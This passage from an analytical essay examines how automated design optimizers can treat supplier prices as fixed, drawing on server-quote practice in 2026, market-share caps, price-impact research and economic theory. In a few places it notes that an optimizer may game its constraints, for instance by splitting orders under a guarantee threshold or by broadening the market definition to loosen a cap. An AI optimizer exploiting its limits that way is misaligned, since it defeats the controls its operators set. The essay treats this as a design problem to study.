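Sellers often quote several prices, depending on the quantity. Larger orders are usually cheaper per unit because the seller spreads the cost of setup and testing over more units. An optimizer can handle such a schedule as easily as a single price, though the results may be odd. If a part costs $10, or $9 each for orders of at least 1,000, then 950 parts cost $9,500 and 1,000 parts cost $9,000, so a good optimizer will never order 950.

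When supply is scarce, the quoted price may rise with quantity. In the straight-line model, a dealer could offer up to 30 units at 115 each, up to 60 at 130 or up to 90 at 145, with the chosen price applying to the whole order. The optimizer finds the best order at each price and picks 60 units at 130, for a surplus of 2,400, and the dealer breaks even. This three-line schedule recovers 178 of the 278 that the buyer loses as a price-taker under a single quote of 133.3. A schedule with a line for every quantity would recover all 278.

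The table achieves this by showing the optimizer that larger orders raise the price of every unit, so the table is a small market model.

There is a good case that fixed quotes give the optimizer no incentive to build a more detailed model of the sellers. The price table is finished before the search begins, and people can read all of it. It contains nothing about what sellers believe or how they might react to pressure. If the quotes are firm, every possible response from a seller is already in writing, so the optimizer can't raise its score by understanding the sellers better.

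One reason to worry is that the optimizer can now hold back orders to keep a price down, which is how a monopsony (a market with one buyer) makes its profit. Another is that tables from several sellers show which of them is short of capacity, since that seller's prices will climb fastest. Once a company sees that three lines are better than one, it will also want more lines, and then separate tables for orders placed early, in secret or with a deposit. Each addition describes the sellers' behaviour in more detail.

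For a single search, the first case seems stronger, but only if the prices are binding. If the table only estimates what sellers will charge, understanding sellers better would improve the estimate, so the incentive to understand them returns. An optimizer that sees successive tables can also learn from their differences, which raises separate problems.

Such tables would be hard to ban, because the dealer could describe the same offer as three separate products: a first batch of 30 units at 115 each, a second batch of 30 at 145 and a third at 175. Each price is then a constant, so a reviewer who checks the cost formula for a price that varies with quantity won't find one. The optimizer buys the whole first batch and 25 units of the second, and its surplus is about 2,413, slightly more than with the original table.

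### Lange's rule and Hayek's reply

Economists argued about instructing decision-makers to treat prices as fixed long before design optimizers existed. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37), the Polish economist Oskar Lange described an economy in which the state owns the factories and a central planning board sets the prices of materials and machines. Each factory manager has to produce at the lowest average cost, given the board's prices, and expand output until the cost of one more unit equals its price.

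Lange knew that managers in such an economy could influence prices, because a few of them might control a whole industry. Firms in a competitive market treat prices as given because they are too small to change them, and Lange wanted the board to impose the same behaviour as an accounting rule. A price-taking optimizer with a large budget is in the same position as these managers, except that the rule is part of its cost formula, so it doesn't have to choose to follow it.

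The board can set prices without a supply curve by raising the price of whatever runs short and lowering the price of whatever piles up. In the straight-line model, a price of 100 brings orders for 100 units and no supply, while a price of 150 brings orders for 50 and a supply of 100. Trial and error eventually leads to 133.3, where orders and supply are both 66.7. This is one way to find the equilibrium price without a market model, but it takes several rounds of real trade, and a data centre is usually a single purchase.

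Lange's rule also serves a goal that a private company doesn't share. His planning board cares about the combined gain of buyers and sellers, which in the example is 3,333 at the price-taking equilibrium and 3,125 when the buyer acts as a price-maker. The rule is good for the economy as a whole, but a company that follows it voluntarily gives up some of its own gain to its suppliers.

Friedrich Hayek replied in *Socialist Calculation: The Competitive "Solution"* (1940). He objected that if the board revises prices only at intervals, prices will always lag behind events, and managers will keep planning with numbers that people on the spot already know are wrong. He also objected that a board can set prices only for broad classes of goods. Its list would omit differences in quality, time and place, and managers could not take advantage of local bargains. Hayek pointed out that much machinery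 and most ships and buildings are made to order under special contracts. Hardly anyone produces the same item twice within a short time, so there is no record of shortages and surpluses from which to work out its price.

Firm quotes answer the second objection fairly well, because a seller can quote for one particular item, delivered to one place in one month. Large AI systems need such quotes. 刘 (2026), in *最高45%！AI服务器签约后还要涨价，算力争夺战正在改写采购规则*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that sellers configure these systems so individually that customers buy through enquiries and project quotes and rarely at a public price. The objection about time is harder to meet. A quote has to stay fixed long enough to design something, and it becomes less accurate as the true price moves. When that gap became expensive in the server market in 2026, sellers sought to raise prices even after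 signing contracts.

### Server quotes in 2026

Sellers began shortening how long their price quotes stayed valid at the end of 2025. Lenovo reportedly warned customers that all its current quotes for servers and personal computers would expire as soon as 1 January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dell and Lenovo set to increase server and PC costs*. CRN's *HPE Warns Partners Of ‘Price Adjustments’ On Server, GreenLake Orders* reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) sent its resellers a letter on 5 February that cut the life of most quotes from 30 days to 14 and allowed HPE to change the price of a server order until the day it shipped.

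A quote's validity period covers the time between the offer and the order, when the optimizer runs and the customer decides. Price protection after the order is separate and covers the wait for delivery, which can be much longer. *Cisco Extends UCS Compute Price Protection, Quote Validity To 14 Days* (Burke and Kovar, 2026) cites a sales executive who said some Cisco servers were taking six to nine months to reach customers. For such an order, a 30-day quote without later protection covers only a small part of the period in which the price can change.

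A rough calculation explains why 30 days had become too long for HPE. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to an analyst whom Burke (2026), in *HPE Guarantees Deal Quotes Below $1M Amid Rising Memory Prices*, cites. At a steady pace, that is about 24 percent in 30 days and 11 percent in 14. HPE executives have put memory and storage chips at more than half of the cost of materials in a traditional server, 刘 reports. A 30-day promise could therefore cost HPE 12 percent of its materials bill, and a 14-day promise about 5 percent. (Contract prices actually move in steps, so the loss on any one quote could be nothing or a good deal more.)

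According to CRN's *Pricing Changes In Wake Of Memory Crisis Will Be ‘Rare’*, HPE expected to use its right to change prices only rarely and said it would let customers adjust or cancel their orders if it did. The right to cancel is decent protection for a household buying a laptop, but less protection for a company that has designed a building around the servers and waited half a year for them.

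The short quotes also caused trouble for customers. *HPE Extends Price Quote Validity To 30 Days* (Burke, 2026) reports that HPE went back to 30 days in June, and that one of its executives said resellers had struggled to get customers to decide before a 14-day quote expired. HPE could make the change because it expected component prices to rise more slowly. It was also working on long-term capacity agreements with its suppliers. Dell also moved from 14 to 30 days. In *Dell Matches HPE's 30-Day Price Quote Validity*, a source close to the company told CRN that Dell had become confident enough to do so because it could see its component costs more clearly. Both companies lengthened their quotes when their forecasts improved, as one would expect if the company giving the quote now does the forecasting.

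On 4 August HPE went further and guaranteed its prices from quote to shipment, but only for deals below $1 million. That covers most of its transactions for servers, storage and GreenLake Flex, its pay-as-you-go service. Burke reports that prices were still rising and that some competitors were charging up to double their original quotes when they shipped. One reseller said some customers had stopped buying because they no longer believed the prices they were given.

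Cisco was the most cautious, with server quotes that lasted seven days until 16 August, when it extended them to 14. One reseller told Burke and Kovar that even this was short, and that it had been coaching customers to speed up their purchasing for critical projects. A computer can easily run a design search within seven days, but it is much less clear that a company can then check the result, approve the budget and place the order in the time left.

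None of these terms was as generous to large orders. Dell's standard terms of 13 November 2026 keep quotes open for 30 days but allow Dell to raise the price or cancel after it has accepted an order, unless a separate written agreement takes precedence. Lenovo's terms let it adjust the price even after it has charged the customer, 刘 reports. Later in November, ICTjournal's *Serveurs IA* (2026) relayed a Financial Times finding that Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro were asking some customers for 25, 30 or 45 percent more than the price agreed months earlier. HPE could have done this without breaking its August guarantee, which stops at $1 million.

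### A $549 million order

The most detailed case is the trading firm XTX Markets' lawsuit against Dell in Ireland's High Court. In November 2025, XTX's Finnish subsidiary agreed to buy 1,680 servers with Nvidia chips for a data centre in Kajaani, Finland. According to the Irish Examiner's *Dell sued over $70m price increase for data centre servers*, XTX claims that the agreed price was about $549 million and that it paid $5 million on top of the original quote to avoid later increases. Delivery slipped by two months. Dell then asked for another $62 million to $70 million because its components had become more expensive, and suggested it might ask for more.

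Dell disputes XTX's claims. It said it wasn't willing to lose tens of millions of dollars on the deal, and that other customers facing price increases had tried different suppliers, then come back and paid. The server deal is going ahead because about $70 million is in escrow, held by a third party until the dispute is over. The judge adjourned the case to December 2026. There was no final ruling when 刘 wrote about the case on 24 November, and none had been reported by early December.

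The $5 million looks small for what XTX says it bought. It is less than 1 percent of the price, while the increase Dell wanted is 11 to 13 percent. As pure insurance against an extra $66 million, it would have been a fair price only if the chance of such a rise was about 1 in 13. Contract prices for server memory had already risen by 64 percent in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce expected them to rise by about another 270 percent during 2026. The original quote may also have included some allowance for risk.

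Ordinary insurers survive underpriced policies because few of their customers' houses burn down in the same year, but a rise in memory prices affects every server order at once. Dell had $95 billion of undelivered AI server orders in mid-2026, by 刘's figures, and absorbing a 12 percent cost increase on all of them would cost more than $11 billion. Lenovo's finance chief told the same reporter that customers would happily queue for two years, but that Lenovo was unlikely to sign two-year contracts because it needed to protect its cash.

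The buyer's position gets worse after it has chosen a design. Before then, an optimizer can treat a 12 percent price increase as a new input and might choose fewer servers or a different kind. Afterwards, the building, power supply and software all depend on the original choice, and the seller knows it. In the straight-line model, a 12 percent price increase on an order of 66.7 units removes nearly half of the buyer's surplus. Dell's remark about customers who left and came back suggests that the alternatives in 2026 were not good enough to protect them.

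HPE guaranteed the price of deals below $1 million, while Dell contested the price of a deal more than 500 times that size. An optimizer needs a guarantee least for small orders, because a small buyer loses little by planning with slightly wrong prices and can usually buy elsewhere. One lawsuit and one company's sales terms are weak evidence for a general rule. Dell's increase also came from the whole market's demand for memory, with no sign that XTX's own order had moved the price, so the case is about who will carry a large risk. But an optimizer that treated XTX's agreed price as a constant would have made the same mistake whatever caused the increase.

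The $1 million threshold could also tempt a large buyer to split one order into several hundred small ones. An optimizer with that threshold in its price table may well propose the split itself. HPE's sales staff would presumably notice, but how quickly would depend on the people involved.

### Memory contracts for five years

The largest customers get stable prices another way, by dealing directly with memory makers. By July 2026 Samsung had signed five-year supply agreements with five leading data centre customers and was close to signing with five more, according to Wang (2026) in *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028*. Han reports that by October such contracts covered up to 70 percent of the big memory makers' capacity.

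These agreements are an exception to the pattern in the server market. A memory maker can promise memory more safely than Dell can because it controls the factory, while Dell has to buy the memory. The customer also gives up more than it does with a quote, since it can't let the agreement lapse if the design changes and often has to pay a deposit.

Being a large customer doesn't guarantee a fixed price. Ford and King (2026), in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*, report that some of Nvidia's biggest customers heard in August that its AI servers would become more expensive. Nor can a buyer as large as OpenAI take the market as given. Its first agreements with Samsung and SK hynix, the letters of intent of October 2025, envisage up to 900,000 wafers a month by 2029. The chairman of SK hynix's parent group, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), said this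 was about double the world's monthly production of high-bandwidth memory at the time. No seller could quote a price for that quantity from existing supply. Somebody has to predict whether the factories will exist, what they will cost and who else will want their output, and the two sides have to bargain over the answers. So the optimizer gets its constant price only after people have built and used an elaborate market model.

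Contracts on this scale also change the market for everyone who needs more than they reserved. If 70 percent of output is already committed, an extra order for 1 percent of the world's memory is more than 3 percent of what remains, so it moves the price further than it would have before. A company with a five-year agreement can therefore be a price-taker for the memory it planned for but still have a very large effect on the price of any more it buys.

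Even for the memory under contract, the contract price may be the wrong number to give the optimizer. Suppose a company has agreed to buy memory at $15 a gigabyte, the market price rises to $45, and the company is building several data centres at once. An optimizer that counts memory at $15 will use it freely, and another project will have to buy more at $45 or do without. If the company must pay for the memory either way and has no other use for it, using it in the design adds no cost. The right figure is what the memory would be worth in its next best use. No seller can quote that figure, because it depends on the company's other projects. Someone inside the company has to set an internal price and revise it as those projects change, which is the job Lange gave to the planning board.

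## Caps on the share of a market

A company that can't get firm quotes for everything it needs can instead keep its orders small compared with the market. Bank and Kramkov's condition for using fixed prices is that the market can easily absorb the buyer's trades. A cap turns this condition into a number, such as 5 percent of monthly sales. The optimizer then plans with list prices because its orders should barely move them. Stock traders have used similar limits for years, and researchers have measured how much the traders' orders still move the price.

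### Trading a fixed share of the volume

An investor who wants to buy a large block of shares usually uses an algorithm that splits the purchase into many small orders. A percentage-of-volume algorithm keeps the investor's trades at a fixed percentage of total trading volume, which traders call the participation rate. It counts the shares traded over a short window, such as the past minute, sends orders for the chosen percentage of that number, and repeats until it has bought the whole block.

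Suppose the investor wants three times as many shares as the market trades in a day. If the algorithm buys 10 percent of each day's volume, the order takes about 30 days, or 60 if trading slows to half its usual pace. *Effective Trade Execution* (Cesari, Marzo and Zagaglia, 2012) notes that the investor therefore can't be sure of finishing by a given date.

The algorithm also has to count its own trades in the total volume. If other people trade 900 shares and it buys 10 percent of that, or 90, its share of the total is only 9.1 percent. To reach 10 percent it has to buy 100, which is 90 divided by one minus the participation rate.

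Several investors may use such algorithms in the same market. If five of them each account for 10 percent of trading, together they make up half of it, although each stays within its own limit. Cesari and colleagues warn that this competition can move the price sharply in thinly traded shares, so traders often add a price limit. Some also set a maximum trade size, or use a version that slows down when the price moves away from a benchmark.

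A trader usually starts with an order whose size somebody else has chosen, and the participation rate only controls how fast the algorithm carries it out. A design optimizer chooses the quantity itself, so its cap has to limit the total:

largest order = cap × volume per day × days until delivery

If a market sells 1,000 tonnes of copper a day and the company needs its copper within 30 days, a 10 percent cap allows designs that use up to 3,000 tonnes.

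### The square-root law

For large orders in financial markets, price impact follows a simple formula surprisingly well:

impact ≈ Yσ√(Q/V)

Here Q is the size of the order and V is the volume the whole market trades in a day. The daily volatility, σ, is the typical size of a day's price change, and Y is a number near 1 that researchers estimate from data. With σ = 2 percent and Y = 1, the formula gives these results:

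| Order as a share of daily volume | Price rise by the end of the order | Average extra cost per share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.13% |
| 10% | 0.63% | 0.42% |
| 25% | 1.00% | 0.67% |

The averages assume that the price also climbs along a square-root curve while the order is under way, as *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) says it does in real markets. Only the last shares then cost the full 0.63 or 1 percent more, because the investor bought the earlier ones at lower prices.

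An order's impact shrinks more slowly than its size. An order of 1 percent of daily volume is a tenth as large as one of 10 percent, but its impact is still about a third as large. To bring the impact down to 0.1 percent, the investor would have to buy no more than a quarter of 1 percent of a day's volume. Every order has some impact, so a cap limits the optimizer's pricing error without removing it. The total extra cost falls faster than the impact, because the investor also pays the extra on fewer shares. Going from 10 percent to 1 percent reduces that total by a factor of about 32.

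Sato and Kanazawa (2024) tested the formula most thoroughly, in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* They had records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, with codes that let them follow individual traders. They treated a trader's consecutive purchases of the same stock on the same day as parts of one large order, and did the same for sales. They then measured how far the price moved between the start and end of each large order, and estimated the power of Q/V that fitted best. The square-root law predicts a power of 0.5.

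The exponent averaged 0.489 over 2,299 sets of stock data, with a standard deviation of 0.071. (A stock could appear twice, because the exchange reassigned the codes in 2015.) Sato and Kanazawa also ran the method on simulated prices that followed the square-root law exactly. The average was again 0.489 and the spread was nearly as wide, so the small difference from 0.5 probably comes from the method. The average for 1,293 active traders was 0.493. Earlier studies, most based on the records of a single bank or fund, found values between 0.4 and 0.7.

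This is strong evidence for the shape of the curve on ordinary days. It is weaker evidence for a 30-day order, since the method treats each day's trades separately. It doesn't cover crises, because Sato and Kanazawa left out days with exceptional price jumps. For very small orders, they expect impact to grow in proportion to size, as in the straight-line model.

The value of Y is less certain than the shape. Sato and Kanazawa found an average of 0.84 in Tokyo, using the gap between a day's highest and lowest price as the volatility. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) examined 178 days of trading in Apple shares and found 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. Its data contained no trader codes, so it inferred large orders from anonymous trades. At 0.34, an order for 10 percent of daily volume raises the price by about 0.2 percent instead of 0.6 percent.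 Setting a cap from a tolerable error therefore requires choosing between such estimates.

Researchers also disagree about why the law holds. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) finds no consensus among the many theories, and the debate over Bonart's explanation was still going on in October 2026. Without an accepted explanation, it is hard to tell whether the law would apply to memory chips or steel. The earlier studies that Sato and Kanazawa list cover shares, futures, options and bitcoin.

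The formula has no term for speed, so an order for three days' volume should raise the price by about 3.5 percent whether the investor takes six days or thirty. *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) derives a version that matches the usual law at high participation rates. At low rates, however, impact grows in proportion to the rate and to the square root of the duration, so taking four times as long over the same order halves the impact. A low cap may therefore reduce impact more than the standard formula implies, though the purchase takes longer.

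### The cost of waiting

While an investor waits to buy, the price can move for reasons unrelated to the order. Almgren and Chriss (2000) formalized this as a trade-off that is now standard in finance. Buying faster costs more because it pushes the price up further, but it leaves less of the order exposed to random price changes. For each level of risk, there is a schedule with the lowest expected cost, and the investor chooses among these schedules by deciding how much risk to accept.

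A steady purchase over T days carries a risk of

standard deviation of the average price = σ√(T/3)

The order for three days' volume takes 30 days at 10 percent of daily volume and six days at 50 percent. With daily volatility of 2 percent, the standard deviation of the average price paid is 6.3 percent of the starting price over 30 days and 2.8 percent over six. The price is as likely to fall as to rise, so the expected loss from this variation is zero, but a company with a fixed budget may not be able to take the risk.

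Guéant (2012), in *Execution and block trade pricing with optimal constant rate of participation*, worked out the best steady rate:

best rate = (γσ²Q² / 6ηφV)^(1/(1+φ))

γ measures how much the trader dislikes risk. The other two, η and φ, describe how the cost of trading rises with the participation rate, so together they form a small model of the market. If φ is 0.5, a trader whose order doubles in size should trade at about two and a half times the previous rate, because there is now more to lose from waiting. A fixed cap instead holds back the largest orders most.

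*A convex duality method for optimal liquidation with participation constraints* (2014) gives the example of a trader who has one day to sell 300,000 shares, 15 percent of that day's volume. A cap of 60 percent doesn't change the best plan, but with a cap of 40 or 20 percent the best plan starts at the maximum rate and takes longer to sell most of the shares.

Keeping the rate steady is not expensive. Guéant found that a schedule free to speed up and slow down would reduce the combined cost of impact and risk by at most 14 percent. His model also includes a permanent price change for every share traded, and this part of the cost is the same at any speed. If a data centre uses so much memory that it permanently raises the price, buying more slowly won't help, and the company would have to build something that uses less.

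### The limit on share buybacks

The best-known cap in US market rules applies to companies that buy back their own shares. Rule 10b-18 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) protects such a company from a charge of manipulation based solely on the manner, timing, price and volume of its purchases. To keep this protection, the company may buy no more than 25 percent of the stock's average daily volume in any one day. The average covers the four calendar weeks before the current week, so a burst of trading this afternoon doesn't raise today's limit.

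The company doesn't have to follow the rule, but if it breaks any of the conditions, it loses the protection for the whole day. The conditions include using a single broker, staying out of the market at the opening and shortly before the close, and paying no more than the higher of the highest independent bid and the last independent price. Purchases by affiliates and by anyone acting in concert with the company count towards the same limit.

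The 25 percent limit has two exceptions. Once a week, the company can make one block purchase, however large, if it buys nothing else under the rule that day. After a market-wide trading halt, the limit rises to 100 percent of average volume, presumably because buyers are especially needed then.

The 25 percent limit is meant to stop a company from dominating trading in its own shares, according to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Issuer Stock Repurchase Amendments*. An order within the limit can still move the price. With the numbers used above, an order for 25 percent of daily volume raises the price by 1 percent, or half a typical day's movement. A design optimizer's cap is meant to keep its cost estimates accurate, so it might have to be much lower.

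The company's ordinary purchases also raise its own limit. If other investors trade a million shares a day, the company can start at 250,000. As those purchases enter the four-week average, the limit gradually rises towards 333,333, which is still 25 percent of all trading but a third of what everyone else trades. Block purchases don't count towards the average, so the company can't use them to raise the limit much faster.

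### The crash of 6 May 2010

A short averaging window caused more trouble in the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published joint findings with the SEC that September and includes them in its *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. According to the findings, an investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Its algorithm aimed for 9 percent of the trading volume over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

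Much of that volume came from high-frequency traders, whose computers bought some of the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The algorithm counted every resale as volume, so it sold faster even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

In the hour that included the crash, the E-mini price ranged from 1,143.75 down to 1,056, or nearly 8 percent, according to a letter from CME Group, which runs the exchange. Trading then stopped automatically for five seconds. CME Group (2010) says the pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to enter and change orders.

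CME objected to the blame placed on the large order. In a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it called the order legitimate and said the market's mood was evident before the selling began. It also pointed out that the order's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the order was being executed. They were about 5 percent of the 1.6 million contracts traded in the hour of the crash. All three figures are correct, but none measures how many contracts other investors were prepared to hold.

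How much of the fall this order caused is still disputed. For an order of 1.3 percent of daily volume, the square-root law with 2 percent volatility predicts a fall of about 0.2 percent, so either other causes produced most of the fall or the law didn't hold that afternoon. But the cap didn't protect the market, since the algorithm stayed below 9 percent and still sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. A price limit would have stopped it, and a four-week average would have kept the day's resales out of the calculation.

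A cap based on any single measure of liquidity can be wrong on the days when it matters most. In the model of Bank and Kramkov, an order's impact depends on how much risk the dealers on the other side can jointly tolerate. Frightened dealers may keep trading quickly but refuse to hold positions for long, so volume can be high even when the market is fragile. On 7 April 2025, after new US tariffs, E-mini volume was about double its first-quarter average, while the number of orders waiting to trade had fallen by 68 percent from the week before. An algorithm with a fixed participation rate would have sent about twice its usual orders into a market with far fewer waiting offers. CME Group's *Reassessing liquidity beyond order book depth*, which reports these figures, warns against relying on the number of waiting orders and recommends looking at price impact and volume as well.

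### What counts as the market for memory?

For a physical input, it can be unclear even on ordinary days what the cap is a percentage of. Suppose the world makes 100 units of memory a month and long-term contracts already cover 70, roughly the highest share reported for the big memory makers in October 2026. Of the remaining 30, 10 are available in the buyer's region. A 5 percent cap allows the buyer 5 units if it applies to world output, 1.5 if it applies to uncommitted output and 0.5 if it applies to the regional market. Under the loosest definition, the buyer could take half of the memory available in its region and still comply.

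Sales figures have the same weakness as the volume in 2010. When brokers resell a batch of memory three times during a shortage, the records show four sales, but there is still only one batch. Exchanges have long known about this problem with physical goods. A 1999 inspection in the CFTC's *Rule Enforcement Review* found that CME staff compared large traders' positions with deliverable supply, the amount of the good that sellers could hand over. For a design optimizer, the best equivalent is probably uncommitted output that can reach the site in time, though this is the hardest figure to get.

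A share of the market says little about the error unless one also knows how flexible the other buyers are. The earlier calculation for a company that buys 40 percent of a fixed output works for any share. Let s be the buyer's share, and e the percentage by which the others cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. The real cost of an extra unit then exceeds its price by

s / ((1 − s) × e)

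| Buyer's share | Others barely flexible (e = 0.1) | Somewhat flexible (e = 0.5) | Very flexible (e = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 53% | 11% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 111% | 22% | 5.6% |

With a 5 percent cap, the optimizer could underestimate the cost of extra memory by very little or by about 35 percent, as it would if the real cost were 53 percent above the price. One percentage for all materials would therefore be too strict for some and too loose for others. If the company sets a different percentage for each material, someone has to estimate e.

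Waiting for more supply also helps less when buying memory chips than when buying shares. On 6 May 2010, new orders arrived after a five-second pause, but a new memory factory takes years to build. Existing factories produce more chips every month, so a buyer can stay under a cap by spreading its purchases over more time. But if a company needed 40 percent of one year's world output, the upper figure reported for OpenAI's Stargate, a 5 percent cap would make it wait eight years unless output grew. Most of the hardware would be out of date by the time the last of it arrived.

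A market-share cap also requires someone to measure the market. A stock exchange records every trade as it happens, but research firms only estimate the memory market each quarter, and the largest contracts are private. Memory makers know much more, but they are also the sellers. Even the well-established rule for share buybacks requires decisions about what to count. For example, SEC staff exclude trading abroad from the average trading volume.

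The optimizer shouldn't define the market, because a broader definition improves its score whenever a cap rules out its best design. It might also get around a separate cap on each product by using four kinds of memory instead of one. That could be good engineering, but if all four come from the same factories, the company puts almost as much pressure on supply as it would with one. Capping the company's share of the factories' total capacity would avoid this, if someone knows which products share a production line.

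### Many copies of one design

Even a well-measured cap on orders can miss most of the demand that an optimizer creates. If its design for a data centre is good, companies that have never used the optimizer may build it a hundred times, each placing its own small order.

If the single buyer in the earlier straight-line example is divided into 100 companies that each build one data centre, each company's marginal value still starts at 200 but falls by 100 per unit instead of 1. At the old price of 100, each company therefore wants one unit. A company that builds alone raises the price to 100.50 and loses about 0.01 percent of its possible surplus by ignoring that increase. If all 100 build at once, the price rises to 150 and none of them gains anything.

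Suppose everyone else buys a fixed 450 units in this market. Each company's order is then about 0.2 percent of sales, which would satisfy almost any cap, but together the orders for the design make up 18 percent. The optimizer chose its materials at a price that no longer held once the design became popular, even though nobody exploited the market or broke a rule.

If the companies could all change their plans as the price rose, they might settle at the equilibrium price of 133.3. But a company that copies a finished design also copies its materials, and may not have the skill to substitute others. If the price rises from 100 to 150, the saving that made the design attractive may disappear.

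If many engineers run the same software with the same price list, they will get similar designs even without copying one another, and all of them will move towards whichever material looks cheap that month. Engineers working without the software also follow fashions, but their habits and disagreements probably spread demand across more materials.

The developers could limit how many times anyone may build a design, or run the search with the price they expect after the design has spread. A limit is hard to enforce once the drawings are public. The expected price depends on how many companies will adopt the design, which depends on its quality, its cost and what those companies think of it. Predicting this takes a broader model of people than predicting how a few memory makers will respond to one order. The optimizer doesn't need that model if the developers make the forecast and give it only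 the resulting price. A single cap on all the buildings together would also work in principle, but someone would have to divide it among them.

### Choosing the percentage

For a single buyer, the right cap can recover everything the optimizer loses by acting as a price-taker, just as a quantity limit in a firm quote can. In the straight-line example, with the other buyers still taking a fixed 450 units, a price-maker would buy 50 units, which is 10 percent of the 500 sold. A price-taking optimizer would order more, so a 10 percent cap holds it to the same 50 units.

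| Cap | Units bought | Price | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.2 | 104.6 | 834 |
| 5% | 23.7 | 111.8 | 1,807 |
| 10% | 50 | 125 | 2,500 |
| 12% | 61.4 | 130.7 | 2,371 |
| None, at the equilibrium price | 66.7 | 133.3 | 2,222 |

A very low cap can hurt the buyer more than the mistake it prevents. With any cap below about 7 percent, the buyer does worse than an uncapped price-taker who has the equilibrium price. At 5 percent, the optimizer's listed price is more accurate, but the buyer goes without memory that would have been worth far more than it cost.

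If the price list is out of date, however, an uncapped optimizer gets no surplus at all, so even the 2 percent cap is a clear improvement. A cap is therefore most useful as insurance against a bad price list. A company that can get the equilibrium price has much less to gain from a cap, unless it can set the cap at about the right level.

The person setting the 10 percent cap in this example has to know how steeply the price rises, how much other buyers will take and how quickly the optimizer's own marginal value falls. The first two make up a market model. The third can come from the optimizer, which only has to output how much it would order at various prices. The person can then calculate how much a price-maker would buy and give the optimizer that quantity as a percentage of the market. The optimizer then behaves like a price-maker without containing a model of the sellers.

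Guéant's formula for the best participation rate works the same way, since a trader can follow the rate without knowing how anyone estimated η and φ. The best rate changes with volatility, trading volume and the size of the order, so it needs to be reviewed whenever these change. In the memory market of 2026, a percentage chosen in January would have been a poor guide by September, and whoever updated it would have needed current information about the memory makers and their other customers.

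## Splitting decisions across many small optimizers

The company could replace one large optimizer with a small one for each building or subsystem, each buying too little to move the price. Nobody would then have to choose a percentage for a market-share cap, and the small optimizers could treat prices as given because they would gain almost nothing by doing otherwise.

In the straight-line example, that gain shrinks quickly as the number of buyers grows. If n equal buyers replace the single one, each buyer's marginal value still starts at 200 but falls n times as fast, so its own r is 0.5 divided by n. As long as the others' orders stay the same, a buyer that ignores its effect on the price loses 0.23 percent of the surplus it could have had when there are ten buyers, and 0.0025 percent when there are a hundred.

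If every buyer is a price-maker anyway, and holds back only as far as this helps its own surplus, the results are:

| Buyers | Total order | Price | Buyers' combined surplus | Combined gain of buyers and sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 125 | 2,500 | 3,125 |
| 2 | 57.1 | 128.6 | 2,449 | 3,265 |
| 10 | 64.5 | 132.3 | 2,289 | 3,330 |
| 100 | 66.4 | 133.2 | 2,230 | 3,333 |
| Price-takers | 66.7 | 133.3 | 2,222 | 3,333 |

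Ten price-makers already behave almost like price-takers, because a buyer that orders less lowers the price for everyone but gets only a tenth of the benefit, so it doesn't cut its orders much.

If one company owns all the buyers, its hundred price-taking optimizers earn a combined 2,222, the same as a single price-taker would. Splitting removes each optimizer's reason to model the market, but the company still earns 278 less than it could.

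### Why small traders can ignore their own effect

Postlewaite and Roberts (1976) proved a general version of this in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*. In their model, consumers bring goods to a market and trade them at prices that balance supply and demand. Each consumer announces how much they would buy or sell at each price, and can misstate this to shift the price in their favour. Honesty is generally not the best response to what everyone else announces, but the most that any one consumer can gain by misstating falls to zero as the number of consumers grows.

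This holds if the economy grows by replication, so that a market of a million people has the same mix of tastes and goods as a market of a hundred. It also holds if the economy approaches a limit at which small changes in the population cause only small changes in market-clearing prices. Without some such condition, a single consumer among a million could still matter, because the market could be so finely balanced that a slight drop in demand makes one possible price disappear and moves the market to a very different one.

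Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, showed that in a market with m buyers and m sellers, the amount by which traders misreport falls at least as fast as 1/m, and the resulting waste falls at least as fast as 1/m². The table above follows the same pattern, with the combined gain about 3.5 below its maximum with ten buyers and about 0.04 below with a hundred.

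In *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, Azevedo and Budish (2019) ask which market rules make honesty nearly optimal for a small participant. They assume the participant is unsure what the others will report and treats their reports as independent random draws. Honesty is nearly optimal in markets where everybody pays the same market-clearing price, but not in auctions where winners pay their own bids, where bidding low is worthwhile however many other bidders there are.

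Making an optimizer small is not enough to make it a price-taker. If it negotiates its own memory contract, the price depends on how well it bargains, so modeling the seller is useful however little it buys. The assumption of independent reports also fails when the optimizers are copies of one program reading the same price list, because their orders are correlated.

### Sharing a fixed supply

Large buyers can waste part of the value of a shared supply. In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004) found the most that can be lost under a simple rule for dividing a fixed capacity among several users. Each user offers a payment, and the price is the sum of the payments divided by the capacity. Each user then gets an amount of capacity equal to its payment divided by the price. Johari and Tsitsiklis were writing about computer networks, but they point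 out that the users could be factories and the resources raw materials.

If the users treat the price as given, the total value of the capacity is as high as it can be. Users who anticipate the price stop bidding sooner, at the point where

marginal value × (1 − own share of the capacity) = price

A user who has half the capacity bids for another unit as if it were worth half its actual value, because bidding for it raises the price of everything else the user buys.

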